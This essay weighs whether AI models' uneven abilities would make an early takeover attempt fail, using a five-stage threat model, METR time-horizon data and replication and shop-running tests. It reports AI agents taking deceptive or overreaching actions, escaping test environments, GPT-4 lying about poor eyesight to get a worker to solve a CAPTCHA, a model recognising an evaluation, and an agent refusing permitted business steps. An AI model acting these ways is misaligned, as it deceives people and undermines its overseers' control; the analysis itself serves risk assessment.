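# Would the uneven abilities of 2024–2026 AI models make an early takeover attempt fail?

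## What an uneven capability profile is, and what a takeover attempt would need

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent is a model set to pursue a goal over many steps using tools, such as a computer. Frontier models have an uneven capability profile, meaning they are far above human level in some areas and below a competent adult in others. Researchers in AI safety worry that AI systems might one day try to take power that nobody gave them. They disagree about whether an attempt by models of roughly present ability would fail because of their weaknesses, or whether their strengths would make up for them.

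The usual word for such a profile, "jagged", comes from an experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave business tasks to 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. But on a task the model couldn't do well, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

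That study measured people working with a model. The word has since come to describe the abilities of the model itself, and Toner uses it this way in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Among tasks that look about equally hard to a person, a model does some easily and fails at others. Toner's example is that the best models of 2024 answered around half the questions on a PhD-level test but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

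### The profile in December 2026

Models are strongest at tasks where success is quick and easy to check, which lets an agent try, see the result and try again. Examples include finding a security hole and rewriting an existing program, where the copy's behavior can be tested against the original's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks, but did significantly worse on tasks that called for strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

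Judgment here means choosing well where feedback is slow, hard to get or absent. For an update in November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

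AI models' abilities are also uneven within software work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, complains that models misread what a user intends, ignore unwritten constraints and fail to foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition has a commercial interest in how coding agents are seen, but this complaint does little to promote its product. On the benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades whether code is good enough for real projects to accept, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. That score combines many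 criteria, so it is not a success rate.

Long unsupervised work also exposes a weakness in error recovery, which is noticing one's own mistake and getting back on course. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* that small errors over many consecutive steps can compound into larger failures. Toner gives a small example from 2025, when Google's Gemini was competing to sell merchandise online. Gemini wrote a blog post about the technical bugs it had encountered, including a publish button that did not respond, but nearly all of these "bugs" were its own misplaced clicks. The clicking has probably improved since, but an agent that blames a faulty website for its own mistakes has no reason to go back and correct them.

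Physical work is the clearest gap, since a model can't move anything without a robot or a person. New releases also don't always improve every ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence, but took steps back on many forms of usefulness".

### Five stages of an attempt

In an early takeover attempt, AI systems about as capable as today's would try to gain or keep power that nobody granted them. They would have to get through five stages with quite different requirements.

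1. Starting without permission: the agents must get hold of computers and credentials and run there outside anything people have authorised.
2. Staying unnoticed: they must foresee what monitors and investigators will look for, and make no revealing slip for as long as secrecy matters.
3. Gathering resources: they must acquire money, computing power, accounts or human helpers, mostly through long stretches of work with nobody to correct them.
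4. Surviving a response: once people know, the agents must keep running while skilled opponents cut off machines, revoke access and change tactics.
5. Taking and holding control: they must reach a position that people cannot reverse, and afterwards keep the electricity, the hardware and everything else they depend on in working order.

These steps need not happen strictly in order. Secrecy matters during most of them, and a system that people already trust with budgets and passwords might gather resources openly. Coding and hacking matter most for starting without permission. The weaknesses METR lists (strategic judgment, stealth, modelling adversaries) closely match the skills needed to stay unnoticed and survive a response. METR calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". Agents that managed one would have started and, for the moment,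 stayed hidden, but they would still be far from taking control.

No model is known to have tried to take over. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. But as of June 2026, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which, the state says, the company's agents escaped testing environments. An escape belongs to the starting stage, but it does not by itself show what the agent was trying to achieve.

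The evidence on takeover is therefore indirect. It consists of tests of single abilities, experiments on individual stages, and incidents in which agents overstepped for more ordinary purposes. For example, if an agent fails to run a small shop at a profit, it is a fairly long inference that agents would also fail to fund a takeover.

### The weak-link view and the routing-around view

Suppose a plan has five necessary steps and the agents succeed at each of them nine times in ten. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

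$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Now let the agents be bad at one step, so that they manage it only 5% of the time:

$$0.9^4 \times 0.05 \approx 0.033.$$

Four excellent abilities and one poor one leave about a 3% chance of success. On the weak-link view, present models have roughly this profile, and a plan is only as good as its weakest necessary step. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a July 2026 blog post, states this view frankly. The blogger lists shortcomings including unreliability, limited long-term context, poor judgment and openness to manipulation, and remarks that today's models "still can't manage 99% uptime". The blogger does not regard superintelligent AI as a big threat until developers have fixed most or all of these shortcomings.

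*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives better than any human. The car would have high autonomy and high intelligence, but its lack of generality would be enough to make the risk of it escaping human control negligible, because it could do little besides drive.

The routing-around view starts from the fact that whoever makes the attempt also picks the plan. A burglar who can't pick locks looks for an open window. If some detour replaces the 5% step with one that works 60% of the time, the total becomes

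$$0.9^4 \times 0.6 \approx 0.39,$$

and the weak ability has not improved at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more abstract version. The quantity to watch there is the gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap is schematic, since nobody has a common unit for its two sides. But control can be inadequate, on this account, without AI surpassing people in every cognitive domain. It has only to surpass the arrangements that are supposed to contain it.

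Toner gives a reason to take detours seriously. In uneven systems, some abilities are easy to "dial up 100,000x" while others remain a grind, so a system might make up for a missing ability by using an easy one on a huge scale. Mowshowitz adds that AI will gain capabilities in ways people had not considered, and that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will do is "reasoning from a bad premise". If that is right, defenders who have blocked every route they can think of have probably missed some. But plans also run into obstacles that nobody listed, which is why Toner wants more arguments between people who follow AI closely and people with long experience of getting difficult practical things done.

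Both sides can accept multiplying the chances of success at each step of a plan. They disagree about whether some workable plan avoids the step the AI is bad at. The self-driving car doesn't settle this, because a car that can only drive has no other plans to choose from. Frontier models are general systems with some weak abilities, so the answer depends on which of those abilities every takeover plan would require.

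The calculations also assume that the agents get a single try and that errors are never corrected, and both assumptions matter in practice. At 3.3% a time, 21 independent tries give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, so a weak step matters much less when the agents can fail unnoticed and without consequences. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the agents may not get a second try. Errors can also be caught by checking. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives the example of a system that errs 10% of the time and then checks its work with equal accuracy, which brings the error rate down to about 1% for twice the work. Five steps at 99% would all succeed about 95% of the time. Checking helps with slips, provided that the check isn't prone to the same errors as the original work. It helps much less with a missing ability, since an agent with poor judgment will probably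 review its work with the same poor judgment.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which reviews existing approaches to the risk, finds that experts have no consensus on how to account for capabilities that compound one another. Thresholds set for one ability at a time are unlikely to capture this effect. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because moderate levels of two abilities together might be more dangerous than a high level of either, and a very high level of one might be harmless alone.

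### When a weakness binds

A weakness would make a takeover attempt fail only if it is a binding weak link, meaning that every otherwise workable plan requires the weak ability and the AI can't compensate with another ability, a purchase or a helper. Four questions test whether a weakness is binding.

A weakness in some ability is binding only if every workable plan needs that ability. For example, GPT-5 won the children's video game *Pokémon Red* in 2025 by building up one very strong creature and overwhelming the opposition with it. *Current Limitations of LLMs* counts this against the model because it had never shown that it could assemble a balanced team. A commenter objected that the fastest human players win in the same way. Team-building is therefore not a binding weakness in that game. The reply in the comments was that models still struggle to build teams for matches against other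 players, where they cannot do without the skill.

Agents that lack an ability they need might get it from another model, a tool or a person. Toner expects combinations of humans and AI to stay useful for quite a long time because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses, and that could apply to a takeover attempt too. People whom the agents had hired, persuaded or deceived could provide physical labor or good judgment. But any of them may become suspicious and talk, so relying on human helpers may make the attempt harder to keep secret.

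A weakness may only slow an agent down if nobody is probing for it, but it can make a takeover attempt fail if defenders exploit it. Models remain easy to manipulate, and people still talk commercial chatbots into unreasonable discounts. *Current Limitations of LLMs* adds that copies of a model tend to converge on the same responses, so a trick that fools one will probably keep working until somebody patches it. If an attempt relied on thousands of copies of one model, they might therefore all share the same weakness.

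A weakness can stop a takeover attempt only while it lasts. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". (The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, since they found no design useful.) How long the weakness would need to last depends on the plan. Agents that had to act before their developer replaced them would be stuck with the abilities they had. But if they could stay hidden and wait, or if a later model continued their plan, a weakness that lasted only a year might protect people for only that year.

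## How long AI agents can work before they fail

AI agents attempting a takeover could need to work for weeks with nobody to correct their mistakes, whether to gather money and computers or to stay ahead of people trying to shut them down. The best-known evidence on whether agents can work that long is METR's time horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder checkable tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

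The hours here measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might spend only an afternoon on a 27-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), adds detail. Most of METR's 2026 figures are based on a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

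METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one slow attempt compared with an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate.

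Each agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When $p$ is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in March 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

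An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six runs out of six would succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks. The time horizon therefore depends in good part on which tasks a model can do at all, and trying again won't help much with the tasks it can't do.

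### Why the newest figures are uncertain

METR has had few long tasks with which to test models. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. It said the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions. The uncertainty was greater for the strongest models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

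The November update addresses this with tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America. These extend the range of task lengths, but timing people on long tasks is expensive, and in the older set the long tasks were the most likely to have a guessed human time.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating them as exact. If the times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the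 doubling time as well as the horizons.

Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes progress look more impressive than it was in the older part of the trend, when models were improving on GPT-4's four-minute horizon. It doesn't account for the recent gains, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time beyond 30 minutes.

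Errors in the level of the horizon make little difference to forecasts if the doubling time is right. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time matters more, and it has been getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

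### The constant-failure-rate model

A 50% horizon says little directly about the reliability that a long plan would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of fatally failing during each minute of human-equivalent work, however far it has already got. Then its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

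$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so $h$ works as a half-life. If you double the length of the task, you square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

This pattern could arise if a long task consists of many small steps, each with an independent chance of failing, and any one failure ruins the whole task. Ord found that the curve implied by this model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this model, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, while the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

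Now put in the newest figure, $h = 27$ hours. The 80% horizon comes to about 8.7 hours, and the 99% horizon to about 24 minutes. For a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, the chance of success is

$$2^{-160/27} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6%. If the model is right, then an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would almost never complete a month-long operation in one go. Even with independent retries it would need about 42 attempts to have an even chance of one success.

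### Do failure rates stay constant?

An agent's failure rate might rise during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models a task that required no planning. The models had all the information they needed and only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Their accuracy at each step fell as the run got longer. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the model could see, the more new ones it made. Bigger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before they answered reduced the effect.

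One mistake makes the next more likely, which is a serious problem for an agent working alone. But the running total in this experiment gave the models no sign that anything was wrong. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and go back, so the experiment probably understates how well models recover from errors on tasks where they can check their work.

The data from METR's tasks point the other way. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-rate model in February 2026 after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which we can write as

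$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, this is Ord's original model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less often throughout a task, but their $k$ was nearly the same as that of older models.

Here is what a 27-hour horizon would imply under each value.

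| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ($k = 1$) | 8.7 hours | 24 minutes | 1.6% |
| Falling, as for AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 13% |
| Falling, as for people ($k = 0.37$) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 26% |

The constant-rate model is too pessimistic about very long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. At 160 hours, a 13% success rate would give about an even chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, while the constant-rate model implies it would take 42. The 99% column is much less trustworthy, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at that level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

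It is less clear whether the falling failure rate reflects error recovery. Agents may be less likely to go wrong once they have understood a task and got through the early steps, but Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks would produce the same curve. If some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard, agents fail early on the hard ones, and the attempts still running are mostly at easy tasks. The overall failure rate then falls even if no agent ever recovers from an error. The human figure calls for the same caution because it pools people of different ability.

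GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that the mixture explains at least part of it. Nguyen and Fithian also include correlation between repeated runs in their best-fitting model. For an early takeover attempt, a 13% chance of success across all month-long operations might mean that agents would nearly always succeed at about one operation in eight and nearly always fail at the rest. Retrying one of the rest would then be hopeless, but agents that could tell in advance which operation suited them would do far better than 13%. Choosing well between untested plans takes judgment, however, and models are weaker at that.

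### When checking and repair help

The constant-rate model assumes that any failed step makes the whole task fail, but software engineers often recover from failed steps by testing their work, finding the fault and going back to the last version that ran.

Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon splits a 160-hour project into 20 pieces of eight hours. On the constant-rate model it completes each piece with probability $2^{-8/27} \approx 0.81$. If nobody checks anything, all 20 succeed with probability $0.81^{20}$, which is the same 1.6% as before (allowing for rounding). Now add a reliable test at the end of each piece and let the agent try each piece up to three times. The chance of failing three times running is about 0.6%, so the whole project succeeds with probability

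$$(1 - 0.0064)^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

This takes only about 22% more work. The model is no more capable than before, and its horizon is still 27 hours.

This calculation holds only if the test catches the failures, a failed try leaves the rest of the project unharmed, and a second try has a fresh chance of success. The third condition fails for pieces the agent can't do at all. If those pieces account for half of the failures, retries fix only the other half, and the chance of completing the project drops from 88% to about 14%.

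Splitting the work also does little good without the tests. If an agent's failure rate falls the longer it works on a task, giving each piece to a fresh agent loses that advantage. With $k = 0.6$ and no tests, 20 fresh agents would complete the 160 hours of work about 0.1% of the time, against 13% for one agent working straight through. With tests and three tries per piece, they would succeed about 63% of the time.

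Projects suggest that repair can work very well where tests are good. Cotra lists a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and the conversion of a large game, all of which agents had produced by early 2026. Each would take a person weeks or months, while the best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. The results weren't perfect, but they were far better than $2^{-t/h}$ implies. All three projects were extremely well specified, and agents could test their work as they went.

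Cotra made a forecast in January for the end of 2026 and by March already thought it too conservative. Cotra thinks agents might be able to do much of the work on long projects by splitting them into shorter tasks. On this view, few jobs inherently take a year, and most large software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. But Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

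Whether an agent could work long enough to carry out a takeover would then depend partly on how much of the work resembles writing a compiler, where the agent can check its results. An agent can check whether stolen credentials work or a copy of a program is running, but it can't as easily check whether an investigator has become suspicious. If it guesses wrong, it may not find out until it is too late to recover.

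### When a month-long operation might become feasible

One forum estimate, which took Hamilton's results into account, gave even odds that an AI agent could carry out a month-long plan on its own by around January 2029. The calculation starts from the best agents' horizon of about five hours in early 2026. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of work, takes five doublings, or 35 months if each doubling takes seven months, as Kwa and colleagues originally found.

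Both inputs now look too low. Going from 27 hours in November 2026 to 160 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about nine months, which puts the date in late August 2027. The higher starting point accounts for roughly half of the change. Even if progress slowed to the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the date would be around May 2028.

Even odds are poor odds for a secret operation. For a 90% chance of completing a 160-hour task, the constant-rate model requires a time horizon of about 1,050 hours, which the trend reaches after 19 months, in mid-2028. With $k = 0.6$, the required horizon rises to about 3,700 hours, which the trend reaches after about 25 months, in January 2029. The choice of $k$ therefore moves the date of 90% reliability by about six months, though it hardly changes the date of even odds.

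These dates depend on a trend continuing well past anything METR has measured. Progress could slow, for instance if good training tasks of that length prove hard to make. The dates could also be too late, since agents with good tests already complete some projects of this size. Under both the constant-rate model and its successor, most month-long attempts by today's models would fail because of limited endurance if errors couldn't be repaired. I'd rely much less on that limit for protection against models two years from now.

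### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they have definite instructions and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people graded the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Models fell short on its November tests of judgment, which fits that expectation.

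The gap between forecast horizons and those in real work may be very wide even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own agents. It puts the forecast 80% horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work. That estimate would be about 12 minutes.

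That comparison overstates the conflict with METR's measurements, because the 26.7 hours were reconstructed from a general index of benchmark scores. The 80% horizons in the table above are four to nine hours, which would be roughly 20 to 40 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, measurement error alone can't easily explain a gap this large, and a plan for taking power would resemble the messy work more than the clean tasks.

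Unclear goals are a particular problem for long plans. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests can check whether it has finished, but an agent trying to gain enough influence to be safe from shutdown has no clear way to check. It could complete every task it set itself and still have chosen the wrong tasks, and time horizons would not measure that failure.

The tasks also have no opponents. Ord notes that the original set involved no interaction with other agents and only lax limits on resources. Multi-step hacking tests come closer to a real operation, but defenders change their tactics in response to an attack, unlike a bug that an agent is trying to fix. Once defenders notice an intrusion, the agents' failure rate might well rise as the operation goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton found on METR's tasks.

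Irreversible mistakes matter for a similar reason. In a METR task, an agent that breaks something and then repairs it gets the same score as one that never broke it. In a secret operation, somebody may see the error in a log before the agent repairs it. The agent would then fall short of the 88% in the example of the 20 pieces, however good it was at fixing its own work.

Speed would help the agents avoid detection. If they worked four times as fast as people, they would finish 160 hours of human work in 40 hours, leaving defenders less than two days to notice. They could complete a plan made up of quick, checkable steps before anyone looked at the logs. Speed would help much less if the plan had to wait for a bank transfer, a delivery or a person's reply, and defenders could discover it during the wait.

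## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves, earn money and run a shop

A person or company normally pays for the computers an AI agent runs on, holds the accounts it uses and helps when it gets stuck. Agents attempting a takeover would lose that support and have to replace it while gathering resources. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether agents can copy themselves onto new machines. More recently, they have also given agents money and told them to make more.

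### Copying onto new computers

A trained model is stored as its weights, a very large file of numbers. To copy itself, an agent needs that file, computers powerful enough to run the model, and continued access to those computers. Agents built on open-weight models can get the file more easily, because anyone can download it.

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the first well-known tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), it built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving without anyone supporting them. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the harder ones. In a separate test that year, GPT-4 made up for an ability it lacked by getting help from a person. It needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. With a researcher helping it use TaskRabbit,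 it messaged a worker there, claimed to have poor eyesight and got the worker to solve the puzzle.

Two years later, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much larger set of tests, *RepliBench* (2025). They split replication into getting resources, getting the model's weights, copying onto new machines and staying there, and wrote 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest version of each family, it had those odds on only 9. Models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves and copy weights out past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

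One success in ten tries is a lenient standard. An agent that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet it, since

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52.$$

The nine failures may not matter when an agent is trying to rent a server, but they would matter a great deal if it were trying to steal model weights from a company that was watching.

Success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% for the best models of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), though AISI still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. METR's 2026 study of AI companies looked at a more realistic setting. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents inside the companies could take roughly as much computing power as their human user had access to and set up machines to run more agents on it.

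The company would pay to run those extra agents. A copy outside the company would stop running as soon as nobody paid for its server, unless it could earn the money or steal what it needed.

### Running a simulated vending machine

The longest-running test of whether agents can earn money is a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025). Agents run a vending machine, and must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has run most of the experiments in this area. One reason for the test was that AI systems would need to acquire capital in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

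The agents struggled to do individually easy jobs consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that fell apart. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and sometimes it entered a "meltdown" loop about something unrelated, from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. The problem looks more like the weakness in error recovery seen in other long tasks.

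The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. It adds better tools for notes and reminders, but also suppliers who overcharge or switch the goods, reliable suppliers who go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over several runs.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, averaged $8,018, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores, with a gain of $822 a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Astra's score is about a quarter of that, and at $822 a month the record would take nearly five more years to reach it. I wouldn't put much weight on that date, because Andon calculated what a good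 strategy could earn rather than measuring how people did in the game, and progress may not stay linear.

Newer models also don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. In November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Fable recognised the test and recalled details of its demand model from the paper. Fable treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible tricks. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A low score like this may reflect the model's assumptions about the test more than its ability to run a business.

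In the simulation, at least, the best agents could easily support themselves. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, and its profit was more than 130 times the $104 in model fees that a simulated year costs.

### Running real shops

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In mid-2025, IntuitionLabs recounts, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Over about a month, according to the account Anthropic published that June, the value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. A second phase, with newer models and better tools, largely ended the weeks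 of selling at a loss.

The agents were still easy to fool after they got better tools. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a similar machine and another acted as chief executive, but reporters talked them into giving away all the stock. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs then tried a full-sized shop, Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the set-up. Andon signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff. A reporter who visited in April found random goods, no price tags and a large number of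 candles (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). 80,000 Hours reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that its scheduling errors shut the shop for three days.

By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to the local news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate also found that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Some of the other $40,000 presumably went on stock and fitting out the shop, which any new business would have to pay for. A gift shop with staff to pay in an expensive city might well lose money under a human manager too. The result is still poor for an agent with generous funding and a good location, but it is weak evidence of how much of the loss was Luna's fault.

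The shop also had a lot of human help. In an interview quoted by Slashdot, one clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Andon Labs held the lease and, as Fortune (2026) explains, formally employed the workers. An agent without a sponsor would need to find someone willing to do both.

### Making money in a few days

Other experiments gave agents more freedom in how to make money and much less time. In METR's 2026 challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made $0 in each of four runs. The model could write complicated software, but here it had to find something strangers would pay for, and it had no quick way to test whether an idea was good.

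The newest results are slightly better. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, 2026, reports on 15 real online businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon gave each business a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email. It banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

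| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away customers who wanted to pay.

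Fable lost more money but came much closer to running a business. It sold printed programs for funerals and energy reports that builders need for permits. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. At the typical rate, the same clicks would have brought in

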